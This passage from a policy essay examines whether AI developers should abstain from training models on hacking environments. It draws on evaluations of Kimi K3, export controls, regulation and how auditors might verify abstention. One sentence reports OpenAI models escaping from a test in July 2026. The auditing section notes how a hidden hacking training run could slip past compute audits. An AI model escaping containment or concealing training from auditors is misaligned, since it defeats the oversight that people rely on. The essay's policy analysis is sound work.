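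A developer that abstains therefore also deprives others of a model whose outputs they could use to train their own models to hack. How much that matters depends on how well hacking skill transfers from one model to another when the stronger model's safeguards block most hacking requests. A dispute about the Chinese model Kimi K3 centers on this question.

#### What the joint evaluation found

Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026. A week later, AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, part of NIST), published the results of their joint tests in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). Moonshot has since made the model's parameters public, according to TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*.

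| Measure | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Leading US models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 24% | 32% | 76% |
| Flaws turned into full control of the program, out of 41 | 0 | 0 | 20 |
| Average step reached in a 32-step network attack | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |

The gap was widest at the end of exploit development, where Kimi K3 never gained full control of the program, while the leading US models did so for about half the flaws. Kimi K3 got more than halfway through the network attack on average. Its safeguards didn't stop it from attempting either kind of work.

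AISI and CAISI describe these results as preliminary. They ran only a selection of tests and estimated Kimi K3's overall hacking skill from ExploitBench alone. They also tested the US models with safeguards switched off. Irregular's separate evaluation, *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, found much the same pattern. It reports that the model was clearly more reliable than GLM-5.2 in long attacks but had no confirmed successes on the company's hardest set of tests.

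#### Did distillation leave the hacking skill behind?

In the week after the release, Michael Kratsios, a technology adviser to President Trump, accused Moonshot of copying Anthropic's Fable model through distillation. He defended ordinary distillation, which developers use to make smaller and cheaper models, according to Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026).

The accusation, if true, could explain Kimi K3's uneven results. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* points out that Anthropic's safeguards block advanced hacking requests, so a collection of Fable's answers would contain plenty of programming but very little exploit development. A model trained on those answers could catch up in general skill and still lag at exploits. This explanation is the outlet's own inference, and AISI and CAISI made no finding about distillation.

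Commentators disagree about how much Moonshot relied on distillation. Nathan Lambert, who writes about open models in the newsletter Interconnects, thinks it contributed a little at most (*Kimi K3 the open weights escalation*). Mowshowitz, in *On Kimi K3*, thinks it clearly contributed but explains far from everything. Fable's role, at least, was probably limited, because Anthropic released Fable 5 only five weeks before Kimi K3 came out. Fable's answers could have shaped the last part of training but hardly the whole model.

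Other explanations don't involve distillation. Mowshowitz quotes one commenter who suspects that Moonshot left security tasks out of training, and another who thinks open-weight models still reason less well. The first explanation fits Anthropic's finding that Opus 4.8, which was trained without cyber tasks, also completed almost no exploits on ExploitBench. The set-ups differed, but evidently a strong general model can score close to zero at the last stage without distillation. Kimi K3's failure on all 41 flaws is therefore weak evidence for The Decoder's explanation.

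Only Moonshot's records of what it trained on could settle what caused the weakness, but it didn't last. By October, AsiaOne was reporting that Moonshot had deliberately reduced the hacking ability of the model's successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro.

### A simple model of the delay

Suppose three developers would build AI with a particular dangerous skill at months 0, 5 and 9. If the first abstains and the other two continue, the skill appears at month 5, so abstaining delays it by at most five months.

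Two things can shorten that. The first developer's model may pick up the skill anyway through transfer from general training, after a months. Published environments may also save the other developers s months of work each. The skill then first appears at

T = min(0 + a, 5 − s, 9 − s)

| Invented case | Month in which the skill first appears |
|---|---|
| Nobody abstains | 0 |
| The first developer abstains | 5 |
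| The first abstains, but transfer gives its model the skill after 4 months | 4 |
| The same, and published environments save the others 2 months | 3 |
| The first and second both abstain, with no transfer or published environments | 9 |
| The first and second both abstain, but transfer gives the first the skill after 4 months | 4 |

The effects of abstaining don't simply add up, because only the earliest route to the hazardous skill matters. In the last case, persuading the second developer to abstain achieves nothing, because the first developer's own model acquires the skill by accident before the second developer's model would have.

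The value of a is the hardest to guess. The Cyber-Zero team tested two small models that other researchers had trained for software engineering. The smaller solved none of the hacking tasks and the larger solved 12.7%, which the team took as a sign that programming skill doesn't transfer to security. But the smaller model had trouble following instructions, which suggests its training was too narrow. Opus 5's rapid improvement without deliberate cyber training is better evidence about large models with broad training, and it suggests that a may be only months.

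Five months is a plausible lag. AISI found that two recent open-weight models performed like leading closed models released four to seven months earlier. For most of 2025, the gap was six to ten months. Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation* reports that CAISI put one of the two, DeepSeek V4, about eight months behind in overall capability. For Kimi K3, Lambert estimated a lag of three to five months and Mowshowitz about six. None of these figures isolates the effect of environments. AISI also cautions that its result doesn't predict how soon open models will repeat the jump in hacking skill that came with Mythos Preview, though the blogger Beren expected them to do so within a year.

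The five-month limit assumes that the other developers' dates stay fixed, but followers learn from leaders. Lambert suggests that catching up costs less than finding the next advance, partly because the follower already knows what works. If the second developer was relying on the first one's outputs or announcements, its date might slip from month 5 to month 8, and abstention would gain eight months. The date could also move earlier if the second developer sees a chance to take the lead and hires more engineers.

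#### Who gets the skill first

The date when a skill first exists may matter less than the date when attackers can use it. Imagine that the second developer will publish its model at month 5, whatever the first one does. The first developer has three options:

| The first developer's choice | Defenders get the skill | Attackers get the skill |
|---|---|---|
| Build it and sell it to everyone | Month 0 | Month 0 |
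| Build it and successfully restrict it to defenders | Month 0 | Month 5 |
| Abstain | Month 5 | Month 5 |

Abstention is much better than unrestricted sale because it keeps the skill from attackers for five months. Compared with restriction that works, abstention doesn't delay attackers any longer, and defenders lose their head start. AISI describes the lag of open models as "preparation time" for defenders with access to the best closed systems, but defenders get that time only if some closed system has the skill.

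The comparison changes if restriction is likely to fail. A thief might steal the model, a customer might get around its filters, or the developer might loosen access under commercial pressure. If any of these happened at month 1, attackers would gain the skill four months earlier than under abstention. The argument for abstention therefore depends heavily on doubts that a company can keep a dangerous model under control. The OpenAI models that escaped from a test in July 2026 are one reason for doubt, although no outsider was trying to get at them.

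### When a few months are worth having

A short delay is most valuable when defenders have a specific task to finish. Suppose 1,000 organisations need to install an update for a known flaw, and half of those still exposed do so each month. After three months 125 are exposed, and after five months about 31, so a delay from month three to month five gives three-quarters of the remaining organisations time to update. If it takes a year for half of them to update, about 841 are exposed after three months and 749 after five, so the same delay helps only about a tenth.

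This benefit is limited to flaws that someone has already found and repaired. If abstention also holds back vulnerability discovery, it slows the people who would have found the flaws. The most useful delay would hold back exploit development without slowing discovery or patching. Opus 5 differed from Mythos 5 in roughly this way in July. The need for such a delay may be growing. The cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes countries (Australia, Britain, Canada, New Zealand and the United States) expect AI to shorten the time between the discovery of a flaw and its first use in an attack, according to Lawfare's *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*.

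The Lawfare article argues that it no longer makes sense to debate withholding such models, because freely available ones are already very useful for attacks. That is a good argument about ordinary attacks on badly maintained networks. It is weaker for the difficult exploits that worry defenders most, since Kimi K3 completed none of the 41 on ExploitBench a few months after Mythos Preview had shown what a leading model could do.

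Lambert accepts that the lag between open and closed models is a natural buffer, but thinks that three, six or nine months are all very short, that open models will eventually cross every threshold, and that heavy restrictions might persuade people they no longer need to prepare. Abstention carries the same risk. A company that announces it has left hacking out of training may reassure the organisations that should be installing updates, and a five-month delay does little good if nobody patches anything during it.

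AI also progresses more each month than it used to. If models improve twice as fast, the same five-month lag separates attackers from a much stronger model, but defenders still install updates at the old speed. Defenders also have to rely more on AI to prepare, which again raises the question of whether they have access to a model with the relevant skills.

### Should researchers publish environments?

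Microsoft made an early case for openness in 2021, when it released the code of CyberBattleSim, a simulated company network in which software agents practise attack and defence. Microsoft argued that attackers show no restraint in adopting new tools, and that sharing the simulator would help other researchers automate the work of defenders. It also addressed concerns about misuse by pointing out that CyberBattleSim runs no real attack code. The simulator represents an attack as a move in a game, with a fixed chance of success, so an agent that wins has learned nothing it could directly use on a real computer.

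That answer doesn't carry over to newer environments. Microsoft admitted that the simplicity was also a serious limitation, and later builders set out to remove it. CTF-Dojo runs real programs, and Bugcrowd advertises real vulnerabilities in real software. This realism makes them useful for training, but it also removes the protection Microsoft relied on.

There are still substantial arguments for publication. Universities and small security companies can't spend years building their own environments, so without public ones, only the largest developers could study how hacking skill arises. Outsiders can also check published experiments and find mistakes in published verifiers. The two Amazon papers show that anyone can build a training set from material that has been public for years, so keeping one more collection secret might inconvenience honest researchers more than criminals. Zhuo and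 colleagues argue that openness, balanced with appropriate safeguards, ultimately strengthens security.

Both papers also acknowledge the main argument against publication, which is that their methods lower the barrier to training capable hacking agents, for attackers as well as defenders. A public environment is most valuable to a developer that has computing power and a good model but lacks specialist engineers, and such a developer may be careless and answerable to no one.

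Security professionals were arguing about whether to publish hacking tools long before language models existed. Patrick Fussell, who leads a team at IBM that simulates attacks for clients, summarises the debate in *When offensive security knowledge becomes AI training data*. One side says publishing tools helps criminals, while the other says defenders need the same tools and capable attackers will work out the methods anyway. Fussell thinks the benefits of sharing have usually outweighed the harm, but doubts that this will last. A novice used to need time and practice to turn a published technique into a working attack, and defenders could use that time. AI models now learn from the same publications and do much of that work for the novice.

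Fussell expects the most advanced work to move into private groups whose members trust one another. This would keep useful techniques out of training data for longer. But the profession would be harder for newcomers to learn, and security teams that depend on public research would have to find private partners.

The strength of each argument depends on what the environment adds. A few hundred more classroom puzzles would probably change very little, because anyone can already download CTF-Dojo or build something similar. A large collection of recent flaws in widely used software, with verifiers that resist cheating and give partial credit, would save a trailing developer far more work. ExploitBench is a small public example, with 41 tasks. Abstaining would matter most for collections thousands of times larger, which companies currently seem to hold.

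Researchers can also release part of their work. They can publish their results and a few sample tasks, and give the verifiers only to people whose identity and purpose they have checked. This makes it slower for outsiders to reproduce the work, and somebody has to pay for the checks. A seller such as Bugcrowd is well placed to run them because it already deals with each customer individually and begins every contract with a pilot project. Publishers who are unsure about the risk have another reason to start with limited access, because they can open an environment to everyone later but can't take back a public release.

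## What could regulators or groups of developers require?

A company that abstains alone delays a hazardous skill only until another developer builds it, so abstention would achieve more if many developers had to take part. The European Union's AI rules, the state laws of California and New York, and the export controls that the United States and China drew up in 2026 cover what companies must document or publish about safety, or who may receive a finished model or technology. None of them regulates the content of training environments, so none requires developers to abstain.

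### Six possible instruments

The table sketches a workable version of each instrument that a government or a group of developers could adopt.

| Instrument | Who must comply | What it forbids | How a breach might come to light | Who is exempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure in system cards | Developers of the most capable models | Omitting or misdescribing hazardous training | Audits, whistleblowers | Small developers |
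| Licences for environment suppliers | Companies that sell environments | Selling exploit environments to unchecked buyers | Sales records | Developers that build their own |
| Publication limits | Researchers, through funders and employers | Open release of hazardous verifiers | The release is public | Written results, sample tasks |
| Shared commitment | Companies that sign | Training on listed kinds of environment | An auditor appointed by the signatories | Everyone who doesn't sign |
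| Legal ban | All developers in a country | The same training, on pain of penalties | Inspections, whistleblowers | Licensed defence and testing laboratories |
| Government-held environments | Approved defenders | Copying the environments or using them for other work | The operator's logs | Developers outside the scheme |

Disclosure is the mildest of these, and it would tell outsiders some things they can't find out today, such as whether Anthropic trained Opus 5.5 on cyber tasks. Developers should have to report facts rather than intentions, because they can include hacking practice without meaning to, as Moonshot did. They could report how many environments reward crashing a program, repairing it or taking control of it, and which other models supplied worked examples. The detailed figures might have to go only to a regulator, because publishing that a few hundred hacking environments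 had produced a huge jump in skill would encourage rivals to build their own.

Requiring suppliers of training environments to be licensed would mainly affect trailing developers, which gain most from a ready-made collection. It would do little to constrain the largest developers, which can build environments themselves.

An American law against publishing training environments would probably face a constitutional challenge. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a case about encryption software, a federal appeals court held that the First Amendment protects source code. Although that protection has limits, a funder can attach conditions to a grant much more easily than a legislature can ban publication.

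A shared commitment has a partial precedent. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 AI companies promised to publish safety frameworks, and not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below set thresholds. The companies choose their own thresholds, and the text doesn't mention training environments. A more specific promise could let signatories resume training if an auditor finds that one of them has broken it. Competitors that agree among themselves not to develop a product feature may violate competition law, which is a reason for a government to convene them.

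A legal ban would need a definition that a court could apply. For hacking, the law could prohibit rewarding a model for taking control of a program and permit rewards for finding and repairing flaws. For pathogen design, it could list specific traits and prohibit using predictors of those traits as rewards. This approach doesn't work for manipulation, because a ban on rewarding sales or user approval would outlaw much ordinary post-training. Enforcement would also be nearly impossible against small groups, since the cipher study needed only one graphics processor.

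Government-held environments would let approved defenders train or test models without receiving the files, much as the biosecurity data levels would let scientists work with dangerous pathogen data. But governments can lose control of dangerous files. In April 2017, a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published hacking tools that experts widely attribute to the US National Security Agency. The WannaCry attack used one of those tools a month later and disrupted British hospitals.

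### What existing law covers

The EU's AI Act sets rules for general-purpose models, and a voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, describes one way to comply. The Code's safety chapter asks developers of the most capable models to assess four risks: cyber offence, help with biological and similar weapons, harmful manipulation, and loss of control. The first three match the hazards discussed here. The Code lists filtering training data as a possible safeguard, but it sets no limits on reinforcement learning tasks.

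The Act itself comes closer to requiring developers to disclose hacking environments. Developers must document how they trained a model and what they designed it to optimise for, and the EU's AI Office can request that documentation. An official could therefore ask about hacking environments. Using thousands of them would not in itself break the law, though the developer would still have to manage the resulting risk. The Act exempts models built solely for scientific research and systems used only for military or national security purposes.

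California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. Its heaviest duties fall on those with annual revenue above $500 million, which must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. The state can fine them up to $1 million for breaking it. SB 53 doesn't require them to keep any skill out of training, but if a company's framework included a promise not to build training environments or automatic checkers for hazardous skills, the state could enforce that promise. The company could later drop it, as long as it published the revised framework and its reasons for the change within 30 days.

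New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, also relies on published frameworks. It requires large developers to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in most cases under SB 53. Neither law restricts training environments. Illinois's SB 315 goes further on oversight by requiring annual independent audits of large developers from 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). Such an audit could cover a company's promise not to build training environments or checkers for hazardous skills, if it had made one.

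### Export controls in Washington and Beijing

On 12 June 2026, three days after Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the US Commerce Department ordered the company to obtain a licence before exporting or transferring either model. The order covered foreign nationals anywhere in the world, including those employed by Anthropic (Mayer Brown, *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models*, 2026). The stated concern was that military intelligence officials in countries such as China and Russia could exploit the models (Kim, *U.S. Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's 'Mythos' Over Concerns of Misuse*, 2026, citing Reuters). Anthropic complied by switching off both models for every customer (Bloomberg, *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order*, 2026).

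The department withdrew the requirement on 30 June, after 18 days, according to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). Miller (2026) reported in *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* that the department had by then reviewed the national security concerns.

The order rested partly on a 2018 law that allows interim controls on emerging technologies, Cyber Security News reported. Export law normally covers transfers of sensitive technology, and Bloomberg's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) called extending it to merely using a model unprecedented. The government didn't publish the order at the time, as Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* notes, so other developers had to guess what might trigger another one. The order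 covered only who could receive or use the two models, so while it was in force Anthropic could have trained a new model on any number of hacking environments.

China's proposal is more specific about hacking. In July the Commerce Ministry reportedly discussed controls on closed and open models with Alibaba, ByteDance, Z.ai and other companies, according to FDD (2026), a Washington think tank. On 16 October the commerce and science ministries proposed adding 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI, to China's export control catalogue. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, says the catalogue has one part for technologies that nobody may export and a longer part for technologies that need approval.

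China's draft export catalogue would ban exports of technology for AI-driven generation and mutation of malicious code, and restrict exports of technology for AI-assisted vulnerability discovery. It would also ban exports of AI models trained on Chinese "core data", according to Deccan Chronicle's *China Eyes Curbs On AI, Biotech, Solar Exports* (2026). Exporters of any listed technology must already register before exporting it, under an interim rule that lasts until the final catalogue takes effect, according to the commerce ministry's answers in ifeng's *商务部新闻发言人就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》答记者问* (2026).

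Much depends on how the technology leaves the country. The ministry's spokesperson set out the distinctions for the state news agency Xinhua, as reported by Xie and Huang (2026), in *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》*:

| What a Chinese company does | Treatment under the draft |
|---|---|
| Installs a restricted model on a customer's computers abroad | Needs a licence |
| Installs it on the company's own cloud abroad | Can receive an automatic licence |
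| Releases AI technology as open source | Can receive an automatic licence |
| Shares technology that is already public | Outside the controls |
| Lets foreigners use a restricted model through an app, a website or a programming interface | Outside the controls |

The rule in the last row is the opposite of the American order's, which covered remote use. The Chinese draft also does not restrict training inside China. A developer there could build hacking environments, train a model on them and, if the model counts as restricted rather than prohibited, sell access to it worldwide.

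A general model can both find flaws and write attacks, so it is unclear which part of the catalogue would apply to it. This matters a great deal for open-weight models because an automatic licence for open-source releases can help only with restricted technology. Nobody may export prohibited technology.

Z.ai's GLM-5.3, whose parameters became public in late August, shows how pressing the question is. EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026) reports that in Anthropic's tests, the model completed 50 exploits in 410 attempts at ExploitBench, compared with 56 for Mythos Preview. A difference that small could be chance. So an open-weight model roughly matched Mythos Preview on this test less than five months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. Z.ai said GLM-5.3's hacking skill had advanced faster than expected during post-training, the stage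 that abstention would affect. The draft doesn't name GLM-5.3, and it wouldn't cover technology that was already public.

### What happened when governments tried to control hacking tools

Governments faced a similar problem of definition in 2013, when the members of the Wassenaar Arrangement added surveillance and hacking tools to their shared export control lists. Under the arrangement, about 40 countries, including the United States, Russia and most of the EU but not China, coordinate controls on weapons and dual-use goods. The members worried about companies selling spyware to repressive governments.

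They defined "intrusion software" as software designed to avoid detection by monitoring tools, or to defeat a device's protective countermeasures. It also had to either extract or change data, or alter a program's normal course so that it runs instructions from outside. The controls applied to products for generating, operating, delivering or communicating with intrusion software, and to technology for developing it, but not to the intrusion software itself. In export law, "technology" includes technical know-how that one person passes to another.

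That last item caused most of the trouble. In the example of the photo viewer that fails to check the length of a caption, a researcher who sends the manufacturer an input that only crashes the viewer is probably outside the definition. But to prove that the flaw is serious, the researcher may need an attack that defeats the computer's protections and runs instructions supplied from outside, which meets the definition. Explaining to a manufacturer abroad how the attack works could then count as exporting controlled technology, even though the purpose is to get the flaw repaired. In some countries, explaining it to a foreign colleague in the same office could also count.

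When the Commerce Department proposed its version of the rule in May 2015, security researchers and companies objected strongly. Google said it might need thousands or even tens of thousands of export licences. Hewlett-Packard withdrew from a hacking contest in Tokyo that year because of the legal uncertainty. The department didn't adopt the proposal, and the United States went back to negotiate.

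In December 2017 the members exempted technology exchanged for "vulnerability disclosure" or "cyber incident response", which covers reporting a flaw or an attack to the people responsible for fixing it. They also narrowed the wording on products from operating intrusion software to commanding and controlling it. The American rule took effect in March 2022, more than eight years after the original agreement, and included a further exception for many legitimate cybersecurity exports. The controls had never applied to published software or basic scientific research.

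It is unclear whether these export controls cover an exploit environment. They apply to software specially designed to generate intrusion software, while an environment trains a model that might later generate it. Even if they do cover it, training within one country is not an export unless foreign staff are involved.

The 2017 exemption would also be hard to copy in a law on training. It depends on why two people exchange information, but a skill a model has learned stays in its parameters and can be used for any purpose. A training law would instead have to exempt particular organisations or kinds of reward. Lawmakers could still avoid the mistake of 2013 by first checking the wording against ordinary defensive work, such as proving that a flaw exists or testing a patch.

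### How could an inspector confirm that a developer abstained?

An auditor can't inspect an environment that a developer never built, and so can only examine what the developer did train on and look for gaps in the record.

Training logs are the most direct evidence, because they can show which tasks a model attempted and how the verifier scored them. If an auditor draws n environments at random from a list of N, of which k are hazardous, the chance of missing all the hazardous ones is roughly

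(1 − n/N)^k

If 50 of a developer's 10,000 environments involved hacking, an auditor who checked a random sample of 300 would miss all 50 about 22% of the time. With a sample of 1,000, that would happen only about 0.5% of the time. Having a language model search the whole list might work better. Either way, the auditor would have to look at what each verifier rewards, because the developer may not have labelled its security tasks as such.

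This works only if the list is complete. A developer could train a model to hack in a separate run and leave that run off the list. An auditor could check the list against computing records, because the total machine hours should match the listed runs. But a hacking run that cost $1.6 million, enough for about 8,000 attempts at ExploitBench's tasks, would be only 0.16% of a $1 billion computing budget, and an auditor could easily mistake a gap of that size for ordinary waste.

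Supplier contracts are harder to falsify because the supplier has its own copy, but they provide no evidence about environments that a developer builds itself. The contracts should also cover transcripts of successful attacks.

People inside the company can fill some of these gaps. An embedded evaluator, an outside expert who works within the company, can see plans before training starts and ask engineers what an unexplained run was for. METR's review of OpenAI's gpt-oss experiments is a limited precedent, since METR could judge the method but couldn't make OpenAI publish its risk threshold. Evaluators who depend on a company's goodwill for access may hesitate to criticise it. Employees are another check. A secret training programme would usually need several engineers to keep quiet, and SB 53 protects certain staff who report catastrophic risks.

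Test scores can only give grounds for suspicion that a developer broke a promise not to build training environments for hazardous skills. A sudden jump in a model's exploit development scores, with little change in its other scores, would justify a closer look. But Opus 5 improved enormously at exploits without deliberate cyber training, so a large jump doesn't prove that the developer broke its promise. Scores may be the only evidence about a foreign developer that refuses inspectors, so an international ban would be very hard to verify.

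All these methods seem good enough to catch carelessness and make deliberate cheating risky at a large company, but they couldn't prove that no one anywhere had trained a model to hack.

### Amodei's proposals and the cryptography request

Current law gives outsiders few of these kinds of access. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed legislation that would give them more. Leading laboratories would have to assess risks, submit to outside testing and accept evaluators on their premises, and governments could block risky training. A laboratory would also have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

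A regulator could use the power to block training against hazardous environments, if the law counted a planned run on exploit tasks as risky. It would then act before the model had the skill, whereas export controls apply once there is something to transfer. Embedded evaluators could tell the regulator about the planned run. The waiting period addresses a different problem, how fast AI improves AI, but it would also give defenders some time. Amodei's plan covers only leading laboratories, so a smaller company could still train an open-weight model to hack.

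According to Digg, The New York Times reported in early December 2026 that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research and leave further work to a small team coordinating with the agency. The companies had told the government about weaknesses they had found, which they say pose no immediate threat to the public. Their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*, dated 5 December, did not announce a pause. It said they had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to keep their models from helping people develop new attacks.

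The request, as reported, concerned research rather than training, and the companies responded by controlling access. Abstaining would be difficult here even if both sides wanted to, because breaking a cipher is largely mathematics, which developers train their models on intensively, and success is easy to check by testing the recovered key. The NSA also has its own interest, since it breaks other countries' codes as well as protecting American ones. That is a reason to give decisions about hazardous research to a body that doesn't use the results for espionage.

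### Objections from competition and free research

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, dismissed Amodei's November plan as "regulatory capture", according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026). The charge is that established companies welcome expensive rules because smaller rivals can't afford to follow them. This is partly fair for audits and embedded evaluators, which cost about the same for small companies as for large ones. A revenue threshold like California's partly addresses the problem but leaves small developers unregulated. Leaving environments for hazardous skills out of training costs little, so a rule could require it of every developer and reserve the expensive inspections for the largest companies.

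The objection is harder to answer internationally. If the United States banned training environments for hacking and China didn't, American companies would lose skill that Chinese companies could keep. China's draft would do little to prevent this, because it would stop hacking technology from leaving the country but wouldn't stop anyone there from developing it. GLM-5.3 also shows that foreign developers need only months to reach a given level of skill.

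The commercial loss may be smaller than the objection implies. Opus 5 and Kimi K3.1 Pro both did well at programming even though their developers left deliberate hacking practice out of training. This is evidence from only two models, but it suggests that a company can skip this practice and still sell a competitive product. Governments would lose more than companies because they want hacking skills for espionage and defence. They would almost certainly exempt their own laboratories, as the EU already exempts national security.

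Researchers object that controls meant for dangerous work also stop useful work. The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser makes this argument about cryptography in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less* (2026). She favours careful disclosure of weaknesses but opposes slowing research, because no one can assume that discoveries will stay inside one country or a few laboratories. If honest researchers stop looking, someone else may find the same weakness and keep it secret.

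That argument is strong against limits on studying flaws but weaker against a rule on training. A law that banned only the training of highly capable models on exploit rewards would still let people search for flaws, publish them and use existing models to help. It could also exempt small models, which would have permitted the cipher study and both of the Amazon papers. The exemption would need regular review because small models keep improving, so a size that is harmless today may become dangerous.
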